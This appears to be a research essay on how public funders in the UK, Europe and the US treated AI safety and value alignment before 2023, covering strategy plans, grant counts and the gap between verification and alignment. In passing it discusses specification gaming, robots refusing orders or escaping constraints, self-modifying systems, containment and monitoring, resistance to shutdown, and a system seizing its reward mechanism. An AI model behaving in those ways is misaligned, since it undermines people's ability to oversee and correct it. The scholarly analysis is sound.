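Records from Germany and Belgium are closer to the ERC's than to UKRI's. Germany's main research council, the DFG, funded a junior research group on decisions in situations unlike those in the training data. The danger described in the abstract is that a learned model makes bad predictions because it does not reflect what physicists already know. The word "safe" appears only in the last sentence, where the researchers expect to contribute to "a safe and reliable deployment" of machine learning. An NSF abstract from the 1990s on planning and reinforcement learning ends in much the same way.

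*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, a Belgian project listed on researchportal.be, concerns driverless cars. According to its abstract, machine learning offers "very few guarantees regarding correctness and safety", which discourages people from using it where mistakes have serious consequences. Another abstract on researchportal.be describes automated verification as a way to give people better control over AI. These abstracts are evidence of how researchers wrote, but not of what any council wanted them to write.

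### Did "trustworthy" widen "safe" or dilute it?

Funded projects mostly describe safety in terms of proof when researchers chose the subject, and give more prominence to public trust when a UK council chose it. Nationality seems to matter less. Hirche in Munich and Borrelli and colleagues in California both wanted to keep the guarantees of model-based control while using machine learning, and described the challenge in nearly the same terms. The comparison between researcher-chosen and council-chosen subjects is not entirely fair, because the ERC sample consists of specialists in verification and control, who would be expected to promise guarantees.

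US agencies listed safety among other desirable qualities before the UK did. For fiscal year 2009, they put "safe" in a list with "scalable" and "secure". The British lists add "legal", "ethical" and "trusted", which describe how a system fits into society. An engineer can't establish these qualities by analysing the system alone.

"Trustworthy" doesn't always have this wider meaning. FOCETA, an EU project outside the ERC, aimed to build "trustworthy learning-enabled autonomous systems", but its CORDIS abstract describes an engineering problem. Traditional safety methods don't work for systems that contain learned components and that engineers keep updating.

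In the UK, the older work continued under the wider term "trustworthy". UKRI had planned on about £3 million per node, so the four most technical nodes (functionality, resilience, security and verifiability) probably received around £12 million in total, and trust, governance and the later responsibility projects about £9 million. This division is rough, because UKRI expected every node to combine disciplines. But it suggests that the wider term added problems to the research agenda, such as bias and unclear responsibility, that a proof about collisions would not address.

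Public acceptance is a less definite standard of success than a proof that a drone stays clear of buildings, which is either valid or not. A programme could win acceptance without making any system safer. UKRI saw this difficulty and wrote that systems must be "demonstrably trustworthy" as well as trusted. The hub similarly aimed to develop systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", according to the University of Southampton's *Centre for trustworthy autonomous systems*.

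The word "trustworthy" also became less useful as evidence of how applicants described their work, because UKRI required every successful responsibility project to mention the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme in its title and said it would amend titles that didn't. A search of award titles for "trustworthy" will therefore find these projects whatever the applicants originally called them.

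## Did public funders write about misaligned goals before large language models?

In October 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the US government published a research plan in which it named wrongly specified goals as a danger and asked for work on "value-alignment", an older name for alignment, but few identifiable grants followed. Public funders in this period mostly worried about machines that crash, violate a specification or lose people's trust.

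### A Navy-funded report on robots that act wrongly

The Office of Naval Research had funded work on misbehaving machines some years earlier. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), supported by two of its awards, examined the risks and ethics of armed robots that choose their own actions. The report noted that the Defense Department's then-recent roadmap for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

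Lin and colleagues worried that orders which make sense to soldiers may be too vague for a machine. Military rules require soldiers to limit harm to civilians, but a robot may need an exact number, so that it can tell, for example, whether it may kill one senior combatant if five civilians will die too. They warned that vague or contradictory rules could make robots behave in ways nobody wanted. They also considered a robot that is ordered to attack a house, detects children inside and refuses. The robot may know more than the officer, but an army depends on soldiers following legitimate orders.

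Under the heading "Robots running amok", they discussed robots that escape their programming by learning, revising themselves or building other robots without the same constraints. They thought it would be "quite some time" before a robot could radically increase its own intelligence, and considered hacking a more immediate risk. A shutdown switch might help, but an enemy could use it too.

Lin and colleagues did not think these dangers justified pausing research. They wanted robots to pass increasingly difficult tests, and thought the military could deploy them once the robots' mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. They were partly trying to prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, which also worried the British research council behind the principles of robotics. They also discussed the possibility that the military would cite ethicists'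 work as a reason to go ahead without fixing anything. The awards show that the Navy was willing to fund work on such questions, but the researchers drew up the list of dangers themselves.

### The 2016 research plan

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, set priorities for federally funded AI research in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). NITRD, the programme that had coordinated the agencies' spending on high-confidence software, formed a task force to write the plan. Its leaders were Lynne Parker, who ran NSF's division for intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence.

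One of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The National Science and Technology Council listed four sources of danger. Three were that systems may meet conditions nobody considered during design, that systems that keep learning after deployment are hard to predict, and that people may respond to a system in different ways. The other was "goal misspecification". Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so a system's programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". The agent that crosses lava to reach a charging tile has this problem.

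A footnote to the list cites a March 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomy, so the idea may have reached the plan partly through military research.

The council called for more investment in explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value ...". Other funders had also asked for the first four. As further reading, the council cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere on practical problems such as harmful side effects. It also cited a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

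### The four research needs

The passage on long-term safety is only two sentences long. It raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and then lists four things researchers should develop.

Imagine a program that manages a city's electricity supply and can rewrite its own code. Its designers want cheap power without blackouts.

- **Self-monitoring.** A monitor checks whether the program's behaviour still fits the designers' original goals. If a new version saves money by cutting off one district every evening, the monitor should detect it.
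- **Confinement.** The designers test each version on a simulated grid, and it can't reach the real one until they have finished.
- **Value learning.** The program infers what people want. If operators always keep hospitals running, whatever the cost, it can learn that hospitals have priority even though nobody wrote this down.
- **Resistant value frameworks.** The designers can prove that the program's values will stay the same however often it rewrites itself.

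Some of this resembles research that public funders had already supported. Diana Gordon's agents, for example, rechecked their plans whenever learning changed them. But they checked against fixed constraints, and a program that can rewrite all of its code might also rewrite the constraints or the monitor.

The proof that the council asked for runs into a problem in logic, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* had pointed out. Suppose version A of the program will install version B only if it can prove that B is safe, and B will act only on what it can prove. To approve B, A has to show that B's proofs can be trusted. If both versions reason from the same axioms T, A is in effect vouching for its own reasoning. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. If T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then

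$$T\ \text{is consistent}\;\Rightarrow\; T \nvdash \mathrm{Con}(T)$$

Con(T) is the claim that T never leads to a contradiction, and ⊬ means "does not prove". If A can't prove even Con(T), it can't prove that everything B derives from T is true. A could approve a version that uses weaker axioms, but then each version could prove less than the one before.

The council's requests also conflict with its own list of dangers. If the designers have specified the goal wrongly, a value framework that resists modification will preserve the mistake. *Research Priorities* had therefore also asked for "corrigible" systems, which don't resist when people try to change their goals or switch them off. The council left corrigibility out of its four needs, although it observed elsewhere that people tend to trust systems when they can take back control.

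### The 2015 open letter

*Research Priorities* is one of the clearest sources of the council's ideas. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote it with input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. It was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

The three researchers started from verification. A proof that a system is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can mislead people if φ is false, as when a filter assumes dry brakes on a wet road, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner should clean up as much dirt as possible. In a room with 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans as intended collects 50 grams. A robot that then dumps and re-collects the same dirt nine times scores 500 grams without making the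 room any cleaner.

They argued that no proof can rule out this kind of error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with. They suggested that very capable systems might learn people's values from how people behave. They also wanted research on verifying systems that modify themselves, and on "containers" for systems that might misbehave. These proposals largely overlap with the council's four needs.

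They argued that the research deserved funding even if such systems were unlikely. They compared it to home insurance, which is worth paying a modest amount for even if the house will probably never burn down.

Publicly funded work had influenced the document in turn. The researchers quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents that nobody can make safe, and cited the British principles of robotics as an example of earlier work on professional ethics.

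### The White House workshops and request for comments

In May 2016, the White House announced four public workshops on AI. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) used the language of control engineering to describe the problem for the June workshop on safety and control. Its example was an autonomous vehicle driving through highway construction on a rainy night, and it added that machine learning makes such problems harder because systems change their own behaviour.

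At least one official involved in the plan took part in the same event as researchers who worked on alignment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Dario Amodei of Google Brain, first author of *Concrete Problems*, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had helped draft *Research Priorities*. Both spoke at a technical meeting the day before the public workshop. John Launchbury of DARPA, a member of the task force that wrote the plan, spoke at the public workshop.

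The White House also asked the public for comments, which the task force used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, published excerpts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In MIRI's own submission, Nate Soares wrote that the concern was a machine whose "programmed goals may not match the intended goals", not one that rebels. The council's definition of goal misspecification is very similar, but this may be a coincidence, since there are few short ways to describe the problem.

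Some respondents asked for public money. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that it could help researchers work on aligning AI with users' values before serious problems occurred. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" topics:

- keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people give it little feedback
- making sure it doesn't resist interruption
- preventing it from finding destructive shortcuts to its reward
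- inferring people's preferences even when they aren't perfectly rational

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wanted funding for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". But it wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A respondent from the US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. MIRI chose its excerpts for their focus on safety and long-term outcomes, so they don't show how common such views were among all respondents.

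The White House published its conclusions with the research plan in October. In a passage that MIRI quotes, officials wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The long research plan has two sentences on value alignment, which is consistent with that level of concern.

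### What changed in 2019 and 2023

After a change of government, the National Science and Technology Council published a 2019 edition of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* that kept the passage on value alignment word for word, along with the definition of goal misspecification.

Officials may have kept the passage without reconsidering it. In the 2016 plan, the council cited a technical report by the roboticist Ronald Arkin as "Governing Legal Behavior". The title actually begins "Governing Lethal Behavior", as it appears in the Navy-funded report. The 2019 edition repeats the error, which suggests that the council carried over some of the older text without much checking.

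The new material in 2019 was mainly about how attackers can fool a trained system, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it, which researchers had come to understand better. But the National Science and Technology Council also kept the earlier material on long-term safety and added to it. It wrote that methods for the "containment of AI" must keep pace with AI's capability, and it asked for new ways to test "increasingly powerful systems".

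The third edition, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, came out in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT. In it, the National Science and Technology Council rewrote the strategy on safety and security. The table compares that strategy across the three editions.

| Subject | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | "Goal misspecification", one of four dangers | Same text | "Specification gaming", a long-term risk |
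| Value alignment | Its own heading | Same heading | No heading, but a mention of measuring "goal alignment" |
| The four research needs | Listed | Same text | Removed |
| Containment | During testing | During testing, and with methods that match AI's capability | Not mentioned |
| Existential risk from AGI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named as a long-term risk |

The council described the danger more strongly in 2023 but was less specific about what to do. It named existential risk from AGI "through self-modifying AI or other means", then said only that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. It defined specification gaming as meeting numerical requirements without accomplishing the desired task, which is what the vacuum cleaner does. The mention of goal alignment comes in a discussion of security, in a list that also includes protection against attacks.

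In 2019 the council asked for methods covering the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment" of AI. The equivalent list in 2023 ends with "monitoring" instead of "containment".

The people involved didn't change completely. Polhemus (2016), in *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop On Safety*, reported that the computer scientist Michael Littman would speak at the Carnegie Mellon event. By 2023 Littman worked at NSF, co-chaired the federal working group on AI research, and helped write the new edition.

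### Did grants follow?

The 2016 plan didn't oblige any agency to fund work on alignment. Officials explained in a covering letter that it did not "define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". The sidebar on safety and security in the 2019 edition lists some of what the agencies did instead, including federal guidance on automated vehicles, two IARPA programmes and one DARPA programme on protecting AI from attack, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in AI safety and military ethics. None of the items listed is a programme on misspecified goals.

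Web searches of NSF, CORDIS and UK records from before November 2022 found few relevant awards, and none from the UK. The search phrases were "value alignment", "misspecified reward", "superintelligence" and "inverse reward design", a method that treats the reward an engineer writes as imperfect evidence of what the engineer wants. The table lists three NSF awards and one from the ERC. A dash marks a detail missing from the award's listing, and two of the years come from award numbers.

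| Funder and award | Investigator | Year | Amount | Connection to misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC, UnPrEDICT | Nick Bostrom | 2015 | €2 million | Machine intelligence as a possible catastrophic threat |
| NSF 1652083 | Probably Anca Dragan | 2017 | $461,807 | Robots that take account of their effect on people |
| NSF 1734633 | Ken Goldberg | 2017 | – | Later papers on value alignment |
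| NSF 1723963 | – | 2017 | – | A paper on value alignment |

Goldberg's project has the clearest link to alignment research, although its title doesn't suggest one. CPS-VO's *2020 NRI PI Meeting Long Talk Presentations* (2020) lists it as "SCHooL: Scalable Collaborative Human-Robot Learning", part of a national programme on robotics. At least two papers on value alignment came out of it. One analyses a game in which a person and a robot work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them. The other proposes short tests of whether a machine's values match a person's.

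The third NSF award in the table supported *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a paper from a workshop on AI, ethics and society. The phrase "value alignment" appears in papers from both awards. These papers show that NSF paid for research on value alignment, but not that it made either award for that reason.

The award that was probably Dragan's is a more doubtful case. The National Science Foundation gave it to Berkeley for research on robots whose actions influence what people do, and Dragan applied this approach to driving there. According to the abstract, the method makes robots more efficient and helps them coordinate smoothly with people. These benefits have little to do with the danger of a wrong goal.

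Bostrom's grant was the largest of the known amounts, and it came a year before the US plan. It funded research on how to make decisions when threats are speculative but could be catastrophic. The project abstract on CORDIS lists machine intelligence with geoengineering and biotechnology as technologies that some people think could have catastrophic effects. Precaution is difficult in such cases because studying a danger can itself be dangerous, as when scientists make a virus more infectious to understand it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* describes a plan to combine voting theory with research on moral uncertainty, to help people who are unsure which ethical principles are correct. The project studied decisions about risky technology in general, and its publications include a paper on biotechnology.

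The grant also shows how easily a keyword search can fail. Bostrom had published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, yet only a search for his name turned up the grant. The project's title also varies between sources. Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) uses "Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", while CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* has "Environmental" instead of "Ethical".

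The searches could have missed other awards too, because a web search covers only the pages that a search engine has indexed. Researchers also worked on the problem under other names. VeHICaL's abstract, for example, contains none of the four phrases. The short list is therefore better evidence that the term "value alignment" was rare in public grant records than that the research was rare.

Applicants for public money had little reason to mention misaligned goals. The National Science Foundation (NSF) came close to the subject in its 2016 call for proposals on smart and autonomous systems, when it asked for confidence that a machine would act within its user's intent. In 2018, NSF's *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society* invited computer scientists and social scientists to propose joint projects on "social challenges arising from AI technology".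 Researchers applying for private money could be more direct, and one proposal on the Future of Life Institute's website has value alignment as its central aim.

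## How much public money went to safe AI before 2023, and did its share change?

Misaligned goals rarely appear in grant records, but public funders spent much more on safe AI in a broader sense. The best available estimate, which covers only part of NSF from 2018 to 2022, is that about 6% of AI funding went to research on robustness and safety, and 10% to 15% to trustworthy AI as a whole. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for earlier years, and the estimate's sample was too small to show whether the share was changing.

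### The count of NSF grants

The estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy nonprofit, which studied awards from NSF's computing directorate because NSF had published no overview. The Federation searched NSF's award database for nine terms: "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "ML", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "NLP", "reinforcement learning" and "RL". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year. The Federation wanted to miss as few AI grants as possible and accepted that many results would have little to do with AI. It then picked 100 grants at random from each year, 500 in all.

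Its researchers read each title and abstract and assigned the grant a main research direction, sometimes with a second or third. They set aside grants that weren't about AI. Of the rest, most of the money went to making AI more capable or applying it in other fields. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI:

| Direction | What it covered | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions and under attack | About 6% |
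| Interpretability | Understanding how a model reaches its decisions | About 2% |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models | About 2% |
| Privacy | Protecting personal data used by AI systems | Rose from under 1% to 5% or 6% |

Together the four usually received 10% to 15% of AI funding, with no visible trend. If grants that focused only partly on trustworthiness are included, their share over the five years is about 18%.

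The robustness and safety category mainly covered problems such as a vision model learning a spurious pattern from its training images. It also included work on identifying risks and ways a system might fail, so a project on wrongly specified goals could have been counted there. The 6% therefore can't be divided between alignment and other kinds of safety.

The Federation put NSF's total AI research funding at nearly $800 million a year. If the whole agency had the same priorities as its computing directorate, trustworthy AI would have received roughly $80 million to $120 million a year, including about $48 million for robustness and safety. Programmes devoted to trustworthiness accounted for only around $20 million, so most of the money would have come through broader competitions.

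The Federation gives two inconsistent accounts of the rise in privacy's share, from 0.1% to about 5% in its summary and from under 1% to over 6% in its findings. Either rise would be steep. It began around fiscal year 2020, and the Federation could not explain it. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the flat total. If privacy gained about five percentage points, the shares of the other three directions must have fallen or fluctuated enough to hide the gain.

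### What 100 grants a year can show

Suppose that 6 of the 100 sampled grants concern safety in one year and 12 of 100 do in the next. The share seems to have doubled, but the second sample may just have happened to include more safety grants. The standard error measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{100}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}}\approx0.04$$

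The difference of 0.06 is about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a change real, so a study of this size would fail to detect a true doubling about two-thirds of the time. Using all five years helps only a little, because a steady rise from 6% to 12% would produce a trend of about 1.7 standard errors. The Federation's finding of no trend is therefore compatible with either a doubling or a halving.

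The Federation did not expect the proportions to change much if it sampled 20% or 30% of the grants instead of 10%. That expectation is reasonable for large categories, but not for one that might contain six grants.

The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, partly because the researchers discarded grants that weren't about AI and the Federation doesn't report how many. According to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, NSF counted about 500 new AI projects across the agency in fiscal year 2023, half as many as the search found each year in a single directorate. If the researchers discarded half of each sample, the comparison would be between 3 grants in 50 and 6 in 50, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors.

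The other reason is that the Federation estimated shares of money, and grants vary enormously in size. Imagine 50 AI grants, of which 49 are worth $500,000 and one is worth $5 million. Three of the smaller grants concern safety. If the large one doesn't, safety receives 5% of the money. If it does, safety receives 22%. A standard formula shows how many equal-sized grants would be as informative as a mixed sample, where wᵢ is the size of each grant:

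$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example the useful sample size is about 23, so one large grant reduces it by more than half. The next table shows how easy it would be to detect a doubling from 6% to 12% in each case.

| Grants sampled in each year | Size of the doubling in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 350 of equal size | 2.8 |
| 100 of equal size | 1.5 |
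| 50 of equal size | 1.1 |
| 50, one of them ten times as large as the others | 0.7 |

With 350 grants a year, a study would detect the doubling about four times in five.

Large grants could have distorted the Federation's results. It classified university computing clusters as work on AI capabilities, so one expensive cluster in a year's sample would have reduced every other category's share. The privacy figures may also depend on a few awards. If a sample had 100 grants of equal size, a single privacy grant would make up 1% of the money, so the first year's share of 0.1% suggests that the only privacy money in that sample was a very small grant.

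Sorting grants by hand also introduces errors, as the Federation acknowledges, and they matter most for rare categories. If 6 grants in 100 are about safety and a reader wrongly adds 3% of the other 94, the count rises to almost 9.

The five-year average is more reliable than any comparison between years. With 250 AI grants of equal size, an estimate of 6% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. So it is fairly safe to conclude that robustness and safety were a small part of what NSF's computing directorate described as AI research.

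### What the keywords leave out

A larger sample would reduce these errors, but it would not add grants that the search never found. The search missed much of the older safety research because verification and control engineering have their own vocabularies. An abstract like the one for Edmund Clarke's award on hybrid systems could be written without any of the nine search terms, which don't include "robot", "autonomous", "planning", "control", "verification" or even "neural network". The Federation also left out NSF's engineering directorate, which funds control research.

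The search could also pick up verification research by accident, because "ML" stands for machine learning but is also the name of a family of programming languages. The researchers would have removed such a grant as unrelated to AI.

These omissions affect the safety share more than the shares of most other categories. A project to improve image recognition will almost certainly mention computer vision or machine learning, whereas a project to prove that a drone's controller avoids collisions may not mention AI at all.

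They can also create a false trend. Suppose a directorate makes 1,000 AI grants a year, 60 of them on safety. It also makes 50 grants on the safety of automated systems, but their abstracts contain none of the search terms. The measured safety share is 6%. If half of the groups behind those 50 grants start to mention machine learning in their abstracts, the search finds 85 safety grants out of 1,025, or 8.3%. The measured share rises by more than a third, although the directorate is funding the same research.

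Something like this could easily have happened, because control engineers began using machine learning in the 2010s. Some of their new vocabulary described new methods, and a keyword count can't distinguish those cases from mere changes in wording.

### Estimates for the years before 2018

Figures for earlier years cover AI research as a whole but not AI safety separately. In *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined project abstracts from 13 funders, including NSF, the UK research councils and the European Commission. It counted a project as AI-related if the abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones. "Neural network" was ambiguous because it can refer to a brain.

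Among the funders with data for the whole period, AI funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The OECD's researchers used a statistical method to group the projects into 21 topics under five themes, none of which was safety: general techniques, education and social impact, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, and other applications.

Applying the Federation's 6% to earlier AI totals would miss relevant work funded under other budget categories. According to OECD figures reported by the think tank ITIF (2021), NSF and the US National Institutes of Health together spent about $100 million on AI research in 2001, and 6% of that is $6 million. A few years later, US agencies were spending around $150 million a year on High Confidence Software and Systems, the budget category that included verification. Most of that work had no connection with AI, but some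 of it concerned the dependability of automated aircraft and other vehicles, which belongs in any history of safe automated systems.

An estimate for the early 2000s could therefore be a few million dollars a year, or many times more if it includes safety research that nobody called AI. Better data on AI grants wouldn't narrow this range, because the disagreement is about what to count.

### The European Research Council's portfolio

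The European Research Council counted 1,048 AI projects between 2007 and 2022, with a total budget of about €2.01 billion, or €1.9 million each on average. They made up about 7% of all the projects it funded. The share exceeded 10% in every year from 2015 and reached nearly 15% in 2021.

This count covers the whole portfolio, so it has no sampling error, but the result depends on how AI is defined. An earlier ERC analysis covered 6,707 projects from 2014 to 2020. According to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague's *Analysis of Horizon 2020 research funding*, one in ten dealt with the digital transition and half of those with AI, or about 5% of all the projects. That is less than half the share in the later count for most of the same years. The later count included projects that developed, used or studied AI, so a biology project that used machine learning to analyse cells could qualify.

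The ERC's rising share is evidence that AI spread through European research, but it doesn't show how much of that research was about safety. The ERC grouped the projects by the policy areas they might help. SwissCore's *Measuring the ERC's impact on AI Research* lists these as health, the green transition, agriculture and ecosystems, democracy, employment, and justice and law. The two largest groups that ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024) mentions are health, with 238 projects, and the green transition, with 219. The ERC also discussed ethical questions such as transparency and the use of personal data. A project to verify a neural network could appear under health if the network reads medical scans, or under none of these headings if the method is general.

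### What the wider US count adds

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), the most extensive count of US grants, covers 235,692 competitive grants from 45 agencies, all starting between January 2017 and May 2023. Schoeberl and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a commercial database that assigns each grant to a field of research. The database classified 19,459 grants as AI.

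The share of US agencies' grants that went to AI stayed at 8% to 9% a year, while the ERC's share rose. NSF made 8,800 of the AI grants, the Navy 2,300 and the National Institutes of Health 2,000. More than half of these grants came from agencies outside the Federation's study. The Navy is a particularly important omission because it had paid for some of the early research on planners that avoid harm and for a report on robots that act wrongly. AI also accounted for 28% of the Navy's grants, compared with 13% of NSF's.

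Schoeberl and Dohmen did not divide AI grants by topic, which they left for further research, so their data can't show what share concerned safety. The total number of AI grants is also uncertain. The database lists nearly 1,400 a year from NSF, almost three times the number of new projects that NSF reported for 2023. Part of the difference may arise because one project can have several award numbers, as VeHICaL did, but the definitions of AI probably differ as well.

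### New research or new wording?

The measured share could also change through relabelling, when researchers describe unchanged work in the words a funder currently favours. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that 61% of AI grant recipients were repeat recipients, which at first sight seems to be some evidence of this. If the same researchers kept winning grants while funders' priorities changed, some of them may have changed only how they described their work.

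However, the recipients in their analysis are institutions, so repeat awards are not evidence that any individual researcher relabelled their work. A university would count as a repeat recipient if a roboticist there won a grant in 2017 and a linguist won another in 2022. The 61% is also lower than the 70% for US grants in general. This may be because companies, many of them small, received 23% of AI grants, compared with 6% in other fields.

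Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed research on how funding affects what scientists study. They concluded that "window dressing" plays an important part in funding applications, but that funders' priorities also change the research itself. One study they reviewed found that researchers in Canada and the Netherlands responded differently to national priority programmes. The Canadians seem to have used the programmes as another source of money for existing work, while the Dutch, who had more funding to spare, expanded work on the chosen subjects.

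Gläser and Laudel also describe the reverse of relabelling, where the research changes but the label stays the same. Reviewers tend to favour proposals close to an applicant's previous work, so researchers may use money from an existing grant to start something new. US agencies have limited means of noticing this. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of how these agencies govern AI through grants, observes that they concentrate on preventing fraud and rarely recover money from researchers who depart from their stated goals. The study covers federal grants in general and doesn't measure how often research on safe AI began this way.

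Applicants may change how they justify their work even when the funder's instructions stay much the same. In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg applied to the organisation that became Germany's DFG with a single sentence, "I require 10,000 marks", and received the full amount. For *The Way We Ask for Money*, Serrano Velarde (2018) analysed 80 successful proposals from a later, less informal period, 1975 to 2005, half by organic chemists and half by political scientists. The DFG's guidelines had changed little since 1977, but in the 1990s, as competition increased, applicants became much more concerned to show that their projects would succeed, though chemists and political scientists did this in different ways.

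Her sample contains no rejected proposals and no computer scientists, and she doesn't claim to prove that competition caused the change. But that explanation fits the ERC abstracts in which Marta Kwiatkowska and Thomas Henzinger began to mention safety, although the ERC had not asked them to. Researchers learn from each other, as well as from calls for proposals, what persuades reviewers.

The most useful test compares descriptions of projects with the papers that came out of them. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) does this for health research, using more than 26,000 projects. The EU wanted its themed health programme to move from basic biology towards patient care and health policy. By the programme that began in 2014, fewer than 5% of project descriptions were mainly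 about basic biomedical research. The resulting papers moved in the same direction but much less, and a substantial part of them was still basic research. ERC life science grants, which had no set themes, barely changed.

Relabelling does not explain all of this gap. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues point out that proposals and papers have different purposes and journals may favour basic research. Their software agreed with experts on only 82% of project descriptions. But the results suggest that a count based on abstracts, like the Federation's, can exaggerate how far research has changed, especially in themed programmes.

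### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the Federation's study, and newer official figures still group AI research in other ways. The European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026) returns to the council's 238 health projects. It puts their total budget at €450 million and discusses how they could help make medical AI safe, but does not separate projects about safety from projects that use AI to prevent or treat disease.

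A method for a better count now exists. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* used a large language model, with human checking, to classify 58,746 biomedical projects. Applying the same method to every NSF abstract since 1990 would remove the sampling error and could include verification and control awards that never mention AI.

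## Is a safety constraint the same problem as alignment?

Whether an award for keeping drones apart counts as alignment funding depends on how closely the two problems are related. They overlap, but alignment adds questions that verification and control researchers usually treat as answered.

### The two problems

Suppose C is an automated system and E is a mathematical model of its environment. The specification φ is a set of permitted runs, as in Alpern and Schneider's definitions. Verification asks whether every run of the system in the model is permitted:

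$$\text{Runs}(C,E)\subseteq\varphi$$

Safe control is the problem of choosing or overriding a system's actions so that the system meets a specification. It starts from a model and a specification that somebody has already supplied.

What people care about is the real world, W, and the set of runs they would accept, I, which nobody has written down:

$$\text{Runs}(C,W)\subseteq I$$

A proof of the first claim is enough to establish the second if two more conditions hold:

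$$\text{Runs}(C,W)\subseteq\text{Runs}(C,E)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varphi\subseteq I$$

The model must allow for everything that can happen, and the specification must rule out everything people would object to. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had identified these as the two weak points in proofs of correctness. Control engineers worry a lot about the model, and alignment researchers worry at least as much about the specification.

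Alignment researchers also ask what a trained system will do outside its training conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a system may fail to adopt a goal even if its designers specified it correctly. For example, a system trained with rewards for good behaviour might get more reward by taking control of the reward mechanism than by doing what people want. Finally, alignment researchers have to deal with systems for which nobody has a usable model E, so they can't establish even the first claim.

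### One assistant, two jobs

Suppose a file storage company uses an AI assistant to free disk space and answer customers' questions. For the first job, engineers reuse Weld and Etzioni's constraint that every file must stay on disk or have a backup. The assistant has two commands, one that copies a file to the backup and one that deletes a file from the disk. A small program checks each command and blocks the deletion of any file that has no backup. Neither a copy nor a permitted deletion can break the constraint, so no sequence of commands can lose a file unless the backup fails.

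As with a safety filter, the proof doesn't depend on how the assistant chooses its commands. Even if training had produced an assistant that tried to destroy invoices, it couldn't do so with these two commands. The engineers may still have left out a rule. For example, if anyone on the internet can read the backup server, the assistant can expose every file while obeying the constraint. But with only two commands to consider, they have a reasonable chance of thinking of this and adding a rule.

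A customer asks the assistant how to free space on a phone, follows its suggestion to clear the storage app's data, and loses a month of photographs that the app hadn't uploaded. The assistant itself only produced text. The company can forbid that answer once it knows about the problem, but it can't list all such cases beforehand. The next customer may ask about a shared account, for example, and the advice may reveal an address to a violent former partner.

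Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to determine what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

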